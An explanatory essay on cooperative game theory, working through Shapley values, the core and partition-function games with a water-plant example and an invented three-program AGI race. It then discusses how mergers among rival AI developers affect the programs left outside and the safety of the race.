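# Partition-function games and the worth of coalitions in an AGI race

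## How do economists measure what a coalition is worth?

Cooperative game theory studies what groups of players can gain by acting together and how they might divide it. Economists have used it to share the cost of water projects, explain market prices and measure the power of parties in a parliament. Its standard methods start with a number for what each possible group is worth. In a partition-function game, that number also depends on how the players outside the group have organized. Most of the concepts come from an earlier, simpler theory in which the number depends only on the group itself.

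States or firms that consider running a joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) have to decide how to divide its gains. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a proposal from the research organization Forethought, defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people can do, and do them more cheaply. Under the proposal, nine founding countries would put in money and receive equity, and votes would be based on equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 23% would be sold to later investors, and countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would share the last 10%. The argument for 52% is that the United States already dominates AI and would probably lead anyway. This is an argument about what it could get without the others, and they can argue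 in the same way, since some of them make machines that chip factories cannot run without. Members have to settle such claims before they commit, because they pay in long before they receive any gains, and a member that thinks its share is too small can stay out or look for different partners.

### Three towns and a water plant

The vocabulary is easier to learn on a smaller project. Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1980), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, imagined three neighboring towns, X, Y and Z, that need more water. Y is in the middle. X has 100,000 people and could build its own plant for $6.5 million. Y, with 40,000, could build one for $4.2 million, and Z, with 10,000, for $1.5 million. Three separate plants would cost $12.2 million, while a single plant for all three would cost $10.6 million. The towns agree to build the single plant but dispute how to divide the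 $1.6 million it saves.

The towns are the players. A coalition is any non-empty set of players, including a single town, and the grand coalition is the set of all players. The theory assumes that players can make binding agreements, which a court or some other outside power will enforce. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, contrasts this with non-cooperative game theory, where an agreement holds only if it is self-enforcing. Courts can enforce agreements between towns, but states in a joint AGI project mostly have no court to rely on. Forethought's substitute is a set of kill switches in the project's data centers, within reach of every founding member's leaders, in case the United States tries to take over the project.

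A second assumption is transferable utility: there is some good, usually money, that carries payoff from one player to another at a rate of one to one. Members can then use a side payment, a transfer of money or other value between them, to settle how they share the gains. Since side payments can produce any split of a given total, the total is all that one needs to know about a coalition. (Money fits this assumption well. Control over a powerful AI system fits it less well, and it is part of what the members of a joint project would be dividing.)

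These assumptions allow a very compact description of the whole situation. A characteristic function, written v, is a rule giving each coalition S one worth, v(S), whatever the outsiders do. For the towns, Young and colleagues take the worth of a coalition to be the money its members save by cooperating, compared with building alone. In millions of dollars:

| Coalition | Cost of separate plants | Cheapest way to serve them together | Worth v(S) |
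|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y or Z alone | 6.5, 4.2 or 1.5 | the same | 0 |
| X and Y | 10.7 | 10.3 | 0.4 |
| Y and Z | 5.7 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| X and Z | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| X, Y and Z | 12.2 | 10.6 | 1.6 |

X and Z save nothing as a pair because Y lies between them, so their cheapest plan is still two plants. The game is superadditive, which means that two coalitions that merge are worth at least as much together as apart, because they can still run separate plants after merging.

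*Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a version of the same research for public officials from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), calculates what X would owe under two rules. If the towns shared the bill by population, the obvious method, X would owe $7.1 million, which is $600,000 more than the price of its own plant. If they shared it by water use, X would owe $7.4 million. Both rules overcharge X because they ignore what each town could do without the others. The characteristic function records this information.

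### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of turning a characteristic function into one definite division, in *A value for n-person games*. Suppose the towns sign up one after another, and each collects whatever its arrival adds to the worth of the group already there. This addition is the town's marginal contribution. It depends heavily on timing: the first to sign adds nothing, and the last may add a great deal. So one goes through every possible order, treats them all as equally likely and takes the average. With three towns there are six orders (again in millions of dollars):

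| Order of joining | X adds | Y adds | Z adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | 0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| X, Z, Y | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y, X, Z | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Y, Z, X | 1.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Z, X, Y | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Z, Y, X | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.467 | 0.667 | 0.467 |

In the first row, X signs first and saves nothing alone. Y then joins and the pair saves 0.4, all of which counts as Y's contribution. Z raises the saving to 1.6, so its contribution is 1.2. After each town subtracts its average contribution from the cost of its own plant, X pays $6.033 million, Y pays $3.533 million and Z pays $1.033 million.

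For n players the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ (|S| − 1)! (n − |S|)! / n! ] × [ v(S) − v(S without i) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that contain i, and |S| is the number of members of S. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which i arrives just after the other members of S and before everybody else: those others can come in (|S| − 1)! orders and the latecomers in (n − |S|)!, out of n! orders in all. For X the terms that are not zero are 1/6 × 0.4, for joining Y, and 1/3 × 1.2, for joining Y and Z. They add up to 0.467, as in the table.

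Averaging over imaginary queues may look arbitrary. The stronger argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule satisfying four axioms, which Serrano lists as follows (he calls the last one the dummy player axiom):

1. Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), the worth of the grand coalition N.
2. Symmetry: two players who contribute the same to every coalition receive the same.
3. Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.
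4. Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives nothing.

Shapley's own list had three axioms, because he combined efficiency and the null player condition into one. An average of marginal contributions doesn't appear in any of the axioms, except perhaps the last, but the value that satisfies them all is such an average.

How convincing this is depends on the axioms. Symmetry gives an odd-looking result for the towns. X is ten times the size of Z, but they receive equal shares because each saves 0.4 with Y and nothing without Y. That comes to less than $5 per resident in X and nearly $47 in Z. Anyone who thinks the saving belongs to residents equally will object, and the only reply is that the Shapley value depends on contribution to the saving, not on headcount. Serrano thinks additivity is the axiom least related to fairness, and regards it as a mathematical convenience.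 In 1985 Young, who also worked on the water study, proved that a single condition can replace both additivity and the null player axiom. The condition is that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games gets the same share in both. Only the Shapley value meets this condition together with efficiency and symmetry.

### The core

A division can reward contribution precisely and still fall apart, if some of the members would do better by leaving. The core is the set of divisions of the grand coalition's worth that no smaller coalition could beat by leaving. Write xᵢ for the share of player i. A division is in the core if the shares add up to v(N) and if, for every coalition S,

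the sum of xᵢ over the members of S ≥ v(S).

Francis Edgeworth had the idea of the core in 1881, in a study of trade, and Donald Gillies brought it into game theory in 1959. For the towns, the core requires that no share is negative, that X and Y together get at least 0.4, that Y and Z together get at least 0.4, and that X and Z together get at least zero. The Shapley value gives X and Y a total of 1.133, and Y and Z the same, so it lies well inside the core.

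Many other divisions are also in the core. Y could keep the whole 1.6, and no coalition could do better by leaving, since X and Z can't save anything without Y. X could get as much as 1.2, with Y and Z splitting the remaining 0.4. The core rules out some divisions but usually leaves more than one.

Serrano treats the core as a prediction and the Shapley value as a recommendation about who deserves what. Where players are free to regroup, he says, we should not expect a division outside the core. He admits that this distinction is a simplification, and Young and colleagues give one reason why. If the members of S get at least v(S), the rest can get at most v(N) − v(S), which is what the rest add by joining S. A division in the core therefore never makes one group subsidize another, which many people would call fair.

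The Shapley value and the core can divide the same worth differently. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a market in gloves, where a matched pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. With one owner of a left glove and two owners of right gloves, the Shapley value pays the left-glove owner 2/3 of a dollar and each of the others 1/6. The core contains only one division, which gives the left-glove owner the entire dollar, because if either right-glove owner received anything, the other could offer the left-glove owner a better deal.

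The core can also be empty. In Serrano's example, three players share a prize of 1 that any two of them can take by majority vote. A division is in the core only if each pair receives at least 1. Adding up the three pairs counts every player twice, so the shares would have to total at least 1.5, but the prize is only 1. Some pair can therefore improve on any division, including the Shapley value, which gives each player a third. A theorem of Bondareva and Shapley generalizes this argument. Suppose each player splits one unit of time among coalitions, all members of a coalition give it the same fraction of their time, and the coalition earns that fraction of its worth. The core is non-empty exactly when no such arrangement earns more in total than the grand coalition is worth. In the voting game, players who spend half their time in each of their two pairs earn 1.5 in total, while the grand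 coalition is worth 1.

Real projects can also fail the test. Young and colleagues applied their methods to 18 municipalities in Skåne, in southern Sweden, grouped into six units with a joint water bill of 83.82 million kronor. Some divisions of the bill were in the core, but the Shapley value was not, because it charged three adjacent units 430,000 kronor more than they would have paid for a system of their own. The Swedish planners used neither concept and divided the bill by population. By the study's figures, that rule charges the unit around Malmö 34.22 million kronor for water it could have supplied itself for 20.81 million. IIASA's explanation was that the planners lacked the information for anything fairer. A division outside the core can evidently last for some time if nobody has worked out what the alternatives cost.

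### The assumption behind v(S)

The value v(S) depends only on which players are in S. Young and colleagues could price a plant for X and Y without knowing what Z would build, because they define the cost of serving a coalition independently of how the others get their water. Serrano explicitly makes the same assumption, that the players outside S cannot stop S from obtaining the payoffs the characteristic function assigns to it. In his 1953 paper, Shapley adopted from earlier theory the premise that a characteristic function adequately describes a game.

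By 1967 Shapley was more guarded. He defined v(S) as what a coalition can "assuredly win, regardless of the other players' actions", but warned that this guaranteed minimum can be too pessimistic. Carrying out a threat can badly hurt the players who make it, yet the minimum is calculated as if outsiders would ruin a coalition even when they could do so only by ruining themselves.

In some settings, what outsiders do hardly affects a coalition's worth. *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities* (Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, 2017) gives markets with a fixed set of buyers and sellers as a case that suits the characteristic function. In the glove market, for example, two traders with a matching pair get their dollar however the others pair off. Another of Shapley's examples, a landlord and the laborers who work the landlord's field, also qualifies if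 the harvest is too small to move the price of corn. The three towns qualify if each has its own source of water. If they all pumped from one small lake, the cost to Z of going alone would depend on how much water X and Y took out together, and no single number could be v(Z). Macho-Stadler and colleagues see the same difficulty in treaties, mergers and cartels, where the members' gains depend on whether outsiders unite or stay apart.

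## Why does a coalition's worth in a race depend on how the others organize?

In a race to AGI, each program's chance of getting there first depends on how strong its rivals are, and rivals who pool their resources may be stronger than they would be working apart. An example with three programs illustrates this with invented numbers and is small enough to work out by hand.

### Three programs and one prize

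Programs A, B and C are racing to build AGI, and the first to build it gets a prize worth 100. A has 2 units of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. B and C have 1 unit each. Programs can merge into a joint project, which pools its members' compute.

A coalition's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, which is the square of its pooled compute. If A, B and C race separately, their strengths are 4, 1 and 1, so A wins with probability 4/6 and B and C with probability 1/6 each.

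Racing is also dangerous. Whenever there are two or more competitors, the race destroys the prize with probability 0.4, perhaps because somebody rushes out a system that fails disastrously, and then nobody gets anything. The prize survives with probability 0.6. A coalition's worth in a race is what it can expect on average:

worth = 100 × 0.6 × (strength of the coalition ÷ total strength of all coalitions)

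A's worth against two separate rivals is 100 × 0.6 × 4/6 = 40. If all three programs join, there is no race and no danger, and their project is worth the full 100.

| How the programs organize | Coalition | Pooled compute | Strength | Chance of winning | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All separate | A | 2 | 4 | 4/6 | 40 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 10 |
| | C | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 10 |
| A against BC | A | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 30 |
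| | BC | 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 30 |
| AB against C | AB | 3 | 9 | 9/10 | 54 |
| | C | 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 6 |
| AC against B | AC | 3 | 9 | 9/10 | 54 |
| | B | 1 | 1 | 1/10 | 6 |
| All together | ABC | 4 | 16 | no race | 100 |

In economics, a contest success function is a rule that turns each side's resources into its chance of winning. A common one, the Tullock function, raises each side's resources to a power, which *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls the technology parameter. A power above 1 favors the richer side, as in conventional war, and a power below 1 favors the poorer side, as in guerrilla war. The example uses a power of 2, so doubling a program's compute quadruples its strength. The increasing returns from a power above 1 also make alliances attractive. Skaperdas (1998) showed in *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* that two players in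 a three-player contest will ally against the third if and only if the success function has increasing returns. If strength were equal to compute, B and C would have half of the total strength whether they merged or not. The example assumes that AGI development has increasing returns to compute, but whether it does is an empirical question.

The danger of 0.4 is another assumption. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries in the same two steps: a contest decides who wins, and the winner then has a separate chance of avoiding catastrophe. That chance is 0.85 if the winner raced, which makes the danger 0.15. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a much higher baseline probability of catastrophe, 75% at full speed, with 25% as a cautious alternative, although it also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher gives 5 to 10%. With figures this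 far apart, 0.4 can only be a placeholder. The example also makes the united project perfectly safe, whereas in the *Prizes* model some danger remains (5.8% in the baseline) even when developers follow a common rule.

### Two worths for the same program

In the table, A on its own is worth 40 if B and C work apart and 30 if they work together. A has the same compute in both cases, but B and C have a combined strength of 2 when apart and 4 when together. So v(A) has no single value. The same is true of B and C, which are each worth 10 if the other two programs stay apart and 6 if they unite. Each pair does have a single worth, because it leaves only one outsider, with nobody to merge with.

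This is enough to stop the calculation of the Shapley value. For A, the formula is

φ_A = ⅓ v(A) + ⅙ [v(AB) − v(B)] + ⅙ [v(AC) − v(C)] + ⅓ [v(ABC) − v(BC)]

The table supplies 54 for AB and for AC, 30 for BC and 100 for all three, which leaves

φ_A = 41.33 + v(A)/3 − v(B)/6 − v(C)/6

and there is nothing definite to put in the three remaining places. When economists call the Shapley value of such a race ill-defined, they do not mean that the formula is faulty. It gives exactly one division for every characteristic function, but the race doesn't provide a characteristic function. Three of the seven worths are missing until somebody specifies how the outsiders organize. The choice affects what the players receive: entering 40 rather than 30 for v(A) adds 3.33 to A's share.

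Whether a division is in the core also depends on how a coalition that leaves expects the others to organize. Suppose the three programs unite and agree to give A 35, and B and C 32.5 each. Every pair gets more than it could win by leaving. But A on its own should accept 35 if it expects B and C to unite, and refuse it if it expects them to race separately. The division is therefore in the core only under the first expectation.

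A might have no firm view of how B and C will organize. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs*, let each coalition assign probabilities to the ways outsiders could organize and average its worth over them. If A thinks that B and C will unite with probability p, its expected worth is 40 − 10p, which is between 30 and 40. This gives A a single figure for its worth, but only once it has a value for p. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos do not require these beliefs to match what the outsiders actually do.

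### What a coalition can guarantee

Game theorists met this problem at the very beginning. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded the subject with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), wanted one number for each coalition, and they got it by assuming the worst. They set coalition S against everybody else, as if there were only two players and the outsiders' sole aim was to hold down the payoff of S. The worth of S is then the most that it can secure:

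v(S) = the maximum, over the joint strategies of S, of the minimum, over the joint strategies of the outsiders, of the total payoff to S

This is the minimax worth, and it is the guaranteed minimum that Shapley was still using, with reservations, in 1967.

*The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961) distinguishes two definitions of what a coalition S can guarantee its members. In the alpha version, S can guarantee a payoff if a single joint strategy secures at least that much for each member, whatever the outsiders do. In the beta version, S can guarantee a payoff if it has a reply to each of the outsiders' strategies that secures it. The reply can vary with the outsiders' strategy, so S can in effect wait to see what they do. Aumann gave an example with two allies and one outsider. Whatever the outsider does, the allies have a reply that keeps both of them from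 losing, but no single strategy fixed in advance protects them both. The allies can therefore guarantee less under the alpha version than under the beta version. The distinction disappears with side payments, because only the total payoff to S matters. S and the outsiders are then like two players in direct opposition, and von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the order of moves makes no difference if both sides can randomize.

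Either version makes good sense in a constant-sum game, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. Outsiders can then gain only what S loses, so they do S as much harm as they can just by maximizing their own payoff. The three-program race is constant-sum unless all three programs form the grand coalition, since the worths in every other partition add up to 60. When B and C merge, they gain 10 and A loses 10, even if they bear A no ill will.

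Shapley's reservations were about games in which outsiders can hurt S only by hurting themselves. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, gives the example of a cartel of three identical firms. If m independent sellers compete in the market, each earns D/(m + 1)², where D is a constant that depends on demand and costs. Take D = 144. A cartel of all three firms acts as one seller and earns 36, or 12 per firm. If one firm leaves, the other two could flood the market and drive the price down to cost. The firm that left would then earn nothing, so its minimax worth is 0, and by this standard it should stay in the cartel for any positive share. Ray calls this absurd. Flooding the market would also wipe out the other two firms' profits, so they have no reason to do it. If they keep selling for profit, the firm that left earns 16 when they stay together and 9 when they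 split up. Leaving therefore beats the 12 it earns in the cartel only if the other two stay together, and the minimax worth of 0 can't be used to predict whether they will.

The effect would be more drastic if any program outside a coalition could deliberately ruin the prize for everybody, for instance by releasing a dangerous system. No coalition short of all three could then guarantee itself anything, so its minimax worth would be 0. The only nonzero worth in the Shapley formula would be the 100 for all three together, and each program would receive 33.33. A's larger stock of compute would not increase its share, because of a threat that hardly anyone would want to carry out. B and C together would have to give up 30 of their own to deprive A of 30.

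Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw the difficulty. By Ray's count, more than 400 of their book's 740 pages deal with constant-sum games. When they reached general games, they asked whether their approach had lost sight of cooperation. They answered that a threat can be useful even if carrying it out is not, because the other side may give something up to avoid it. They then admitted that "this is not a justification of our procedure" and appealed to its success in examples.

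Their point about threats is stronger when the same players meet repeatedly. Aumann found that if a game is repeated forever, the core under the beta version consists of exactly those payoffs that no group can profitably break away from in the repeated game. Outsiders can see what a group that leaves is doing, respond to it, and keep punishing the group until its gain is cancelled. Countries that trade every year are in roughly this position, but programs racing for a single prize are not, because once one of them has won there is no later round in which to punish or reward anyone.

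Ray objects to defending the minimax worth as a cautious estimate, because understating what one coalition can get favors another. In the Shapley formula for A, the worths of B and C enter with a minus sign, so a low estimate of what they could achieve alone raises A's share at their expense. De Clippel and Serrano (2005), in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*, take account of this when they define a player's most pessimistic expectations, which assign the lowest possible worth to coalitions that include the player and the highest to coalitions that exclude the player. The worst case therefore differs from player to player, and no single characteristic function can be cautious for everyone.

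### Partition functions

Thrall and Lucas (1963), in *N‐person games in partition function form*, gave up the attempt to find one number per coalition. Their theory keeps side payments but lets the worth of a coalition vary with the way everyone else has organized. It includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as a special case, and the paper worked out the results for all games with up to three players. The definitions below follow the versions now in general use, with N for the set of all players:

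- A partition P of N is a set of coalitions that do not overlap and that together include every player. Another name for it is a coalition structure. Three players have five partitions, one for each block of the table.
- An embedded coalition is a pair (S, P) in which S is one of the coalitions in P.
- A partition function v assigns a worth v(S, P) to every embedded coalition.

In this notation the two worths of A are v(A, {A, B, C}) = 40 and v(A, {A, BC}) = 30. They no longer conflict, because they belong to different embedded coalitions. The table gives the whole partition function of the race, one worth per row. If each coalition S has the same worth v(S, P) in every partition P that contains it, P can be dropped and v becomes a characteristic function.

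An externality is an effect that a merger among outsiders has on a coalition that takes no part in it. Let P be a partition that contains S and two other coalitions, T and U, and let P′ be the same partition after T and U have merged. A game has negative externalities if

v(S, P′) < v(S, P)

for every choice of S, T, U and P, and positive externalities if the inequality always points the other way. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos use these strict inequalities. De Clippel and Serrano allow equality, so that a game with no externalities at all counts as both negative and positive. A game can also be neither, if some mergers hurt the coalitions left outside and others help them. The sign depends on what the players are competing over and how.

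Superadditivity needs a little more care than it did for the three towns. Merging S and T turns P into a new partition, P″, in which every other coalition is as it was. The game is superadditive if, for all such mergers,

v(S, P) + v(T, P) ≤ v(S ∪ T, P″)

where S ∪ T is the merged coalition. The outsiders have to stay as they are, since otherwise the comparison would mix the gain from merging with the effect of whatever the outsiders did in response.

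The three-program example meets this condition. Starting from three separate programs, merging A with either B or C raises the pair's combined worth from 50 to 54, and merging B with C raises it from 20 to 30. Merging the two remaining camps then raises the total from 60 to 100. The game also has negative externalities, because any merger of two programs lowers the worth of the third. A falls from 40 to 30 when B and C merge, and B and C each fall from 10 to 6 when the other merges with A.

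The grand coalition's 100 is also more than the 60 the programs get in total under any other arrangement. With externalities, this has to be checked separately. Macho-Stadler and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Isa Hafalir that the grand coalition of a superadditive game may not produce the largest total, because two merging players may gain less than the outside players lose.

The example's superadditivity also depends on whether the members of a joint project can make a binding agreement about the prize. Suppose that B and C could join forces against A but could not commit to a division, so if they won they would have to race each other, again with a 0.4 chance of destroying everything. Their joint worth would fall from 30 to 30 × 0.6 = 18, less than the 20 they get by staying apart. Joan Esteban and József Sákovics reached a more general result of this kind in 2003. As Konishi and Pan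 (2021) describe it in *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests*, no alliance forms in Esteban and Sákovics's three-player contest for an indivisible prize when the allies' efforts are perfect substitutes. Konishi and Pan found that alliances can form if the allies' efforts are moderately complementary. The members of an AGI project with no court to enforce its terms could easily be unable to commit to a division, and the worth of 30 for BC does not account for this.

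Most applications of partition functions are outside AI. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, list cartels and customs unions among the typical cases, and Macho-Stadler and colleagues add joint research ventures. *Partition function form games. Coalitional games with externalities* (2018), a book-length survey, also covers shared rivers, fisheries and electricity networks.

Even in this framework, the worst case can rule out some payoff divisions, though it doesn't settle what a coalition is worth. In *Discrete Partition Function Games*, Lucas and Maceli (1977) studied a simpler model without side payments, in which each partition gives every player a fixed payoff. They set each player's floor at its lowest payoff over all the partitions in which it stands alone, and excluded any outcome that gives a player less than its floor. In the AGI race, the floors would be 30 for A and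 6 each for B and C. These floors depend only on how outsiders might group themselves, so they involve no threats of sabotage.

### How many worths are there?

The price of a partition function is the amount of information that goes into it. A characteristic function for n players has 2ⁿ − 1 entries, one for each coalition. A partition function has an entry for each embedded coalition, and there are many more of these:

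| Players | Entries in a characteristic function | Entries in a partition function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 15 | 37 |
| 5 | 31 | 151 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 562,595 |

The figures in the last column come from the Bell numbers. The Bell number B(n) is the number of ways to divide n players into coalitions. For one to six players, it equals 1, 2, 5, 15, 52 and 203. The figures in the column also appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), under *Number of embedded coalitions in an n-person game*.

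To count the embedded coalitions, choose the outsiders first. If there are k of them, one can pick them in C(n, k) ways, where C(n, k) is the number of sets of k players among n, and they can organize themselves in B(k) ways. At least one player has to be in the coalition itself, so k runs from 0 to n − 1, and the total is

C(n, 0) B(0) + C(n, 1) B(1) + … + C(n, n − 1) B(n − 1)

with B(0) = 1, for the case with no outsiders. A standard identity, which LibreTexts' *Bell Numbers* proves, states that the same sum continued up to k = n equals B(n + 1). The extra term is C(n, n) B(n), which is just B(n). Taking it away leaves

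number of embedded coalitions = B(n + 1) − B(n)

For three players this is 15 − 5 = 10, and for four it is 52 − 15 = 37.

We can also count the embedded coalitions without any sums by adding an imaginary player to S, the coalition being valued. Each embedded coalition then corresponds to exactly one partition of n + 1 players in which the imaginary player is not alone. The imaginary player is alone in B(n) of the B(n + 1) partitions, so there are B(n + 1) − B(n) embedded coalitions.

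For the nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal, a characteristic function would have 511 entries and a partition function 94,828. Nobody could estimate so many worths one at a time, so in practice they have to be calculated from a model with a few parameters. In Ray's cartel a coalition's worth depends only on how many sellers there are, and a single formula covers every case. All ten entries for the AGI race follow from three amounts of compute, an exponent, a probability of disaster and the size of the prize. This saves a great deal of work, but a mistake in one parameter can affect many entries. Changing the exponent alone would alter seven of the ten.

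## Does a merger among rivals hurt or help a program left outside?

In the three-program race, a merger always hurts the program left outside. One reason is the assumption that the danger of disaster is 0.4 whether two programs race or three. If a merger made the race safer, the outsider would face a stronger rival but would also be more likely to have a prize left to win. The merged program could also be weaker than its compute suggests, since partners who can't hold each other to an agreement may contribute less than they promised and later fight over the prize. Whether a merger hurts or helps the outsider depends on the relative size of these effects.

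### A stronger rival in a safer race

Suppose the prize still has a 0.6 chance of surviving when two programs race, and a chance s when three do. A is worth 100 × s × 4/6, or 66.7s, when all three are separate and 30 when B and C have merged, so that merger hurts A only if s exceeds 0.45. C is worth 16.7s when all three are separate and 6 when A and B have merged, so that merger hurts C only if s exceeds 0.36. The same threshold applies to B when A merges with C.

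| Survival with three racers (s) | Worth of A when B and C merge | Worth of C when A and B merge | Externalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (the original example) | falls from 40 to 30 | falls from 10 to 6 | negative |
| 0.5 | falls from 33.3 to 30 | falls from 8.3 to 6 | negative |
| 0.4 | rises from 26.7 to 30 | falls from 6.7 to 6 | neither |
| 0.3 | rises from 20 to 30 | rises from 5 to 6 | positive |

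At s = 0.4 the same race has a positive externality for the large program and a negative one for the small programs. The reason is that the mergers don't cost them equally. When B and C merge, A's chance of winning drops from 2/3 to 1/2, a loss of a quarter. When A and B merge, C's chance drops from 1/6 to 1/10, a loss of 40%. In general, an outsider gains from a merger if

survival after ÷ survival before > chance of winning before ÷ chance of winning after

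The right-hand side is 4/3 for A and 5/3 for C, so survival has to improve by more than a third for A and by more than two thirds for C.

These thresholds assume that losers get nothing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first program to build AGI could dominate everyone else. They also argue that racing raises risks that winners and losers share, such as a war to stop a rival from getting there first. If they are right on the first point, a stronger rival is less of a threat, and safety matters more. Suppose that a program still gets benefits worth 50 when a rival builds AGI safely. Then A gains from the merger of B and C whenever s is below 0.54, and C gains from the merger of A and B whenever s is below about 0.57. C, the small program, now gains over the wider range of s because it was unlikely to win anyway, so most of its expected payoff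 comes from a rival's success.

### Do fewer racers cut fewer corners?

How much safer a race becomes with fewer entrants depends on how the teams behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early answer that later models of AI races still start from. In its model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams.

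Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same precautions, q. If one of them lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth qe to it. The price is that if it wins, a disaster is more likely by ε. Since it wins only one time in n, this costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting corners when the two sides balance:

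qe/μ = 1/n, so q = μ/(en)

or q = 1 if this comes to more than 1. More teams mean fewer precautions, because a team that will probably lose seldom pays for its own carelessness.

The formula also suggests a value for s. The prize survives with probability μ/(2e) when there are two teams and μ/(3e) when there are three, so if the probability is 0.6 with two, it is 0.4 with three. This is the case where A gains from a merger of its rivals and the small programs lose. Armstrong and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Their model has no coalitions, and its teams start out equal, so it can only indicate how fast the danger might grow with the number of teams.

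The answer changes if the teams know more. When all capabilities are public, the best team wins, and it takes precautions in proportion to its lead over the second-best team. If the probability of survival is again 0.6 with two teams, the formula for this case gives about 0.49 with three, and at that value a merger hurts every outsider. When each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can make the race safer, because only teams with low capability skimp on precautions, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, a merger that reduces three teams to two raises the probability of disaster from 3.1% to 4.7%.

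Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge, as the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. But in their model, a merger only removes a team. The partners do not pool their capability, so the merger does not leave outsiders facing a stronger rival.

Pooling could affect precautions as well as strength. If the leader's margin is what keeps it careful, the effect depends on who merges with whom. With compute as the measure of capability, A leads by 1 unit while the three programs are separate. A merger of B and C eliminates this lead, and the public-information version predicts no precautions when there is no lead. A merger of A and B increases the lead to 2 units. Both mergers leave two racers, and the three-program example gives both a survival chance of 0.6, but the race between equals could well be much more dangerous. If so, the merger of B and C would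 hurt A both by eliminating its lead and by making the race more dangerous.

Cooperation can also make a race more dangerous by speeding it up. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, considers labs that share compute, data and research results but remain competitors. Each lab deploys its system once the value of its project passes a certain threshold. Sharing raises the value but not the threshold, so the labs deploy sooner and have less time for safety research. The probability that deployment is safe is 1 − exp(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is the rate of progress in that research. If λ is 0.2 per year, bringing deployment forward from five years to four lowers the probability from 63% to 55%. Kapelko proposes a fee on every such deal to pay for alignment research. Sharing without merging speeds up the race without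 the benefit of fewer competitors. A full merger would have both effects, and nobody has measured which is larger.

### Restraint without an agreement

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", meaning developers should slow down enough for safety research to catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published later that month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. Their model separates the harm a rival's progress does to a firm from the danger both face.

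Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). If firm i has capability Aᵢ and its rival has Aⱼ, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α greater than β and both positive

A firm's profit therefore grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. If both advance equally, both earn more. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while neither firm is above the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk does not fall as that firm moves further above the threshold.

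Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger with the effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give an endless race starting at the safety threshold the same value as it has under the actual risk. They compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does, and a firm that is behind races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait for it.

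| Effective hazard | What firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are level at the threshold never pace forever |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The limits reflect how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up capability at the rate 1 − g. If both firms slow down, each unit given up lowers a firm's profit growth by only α − β, because its rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. If a firm slows down alone, each unit lowers its profit growth by the full α. Between the limits, the danger is great enough to justify slowing down together but not alone.

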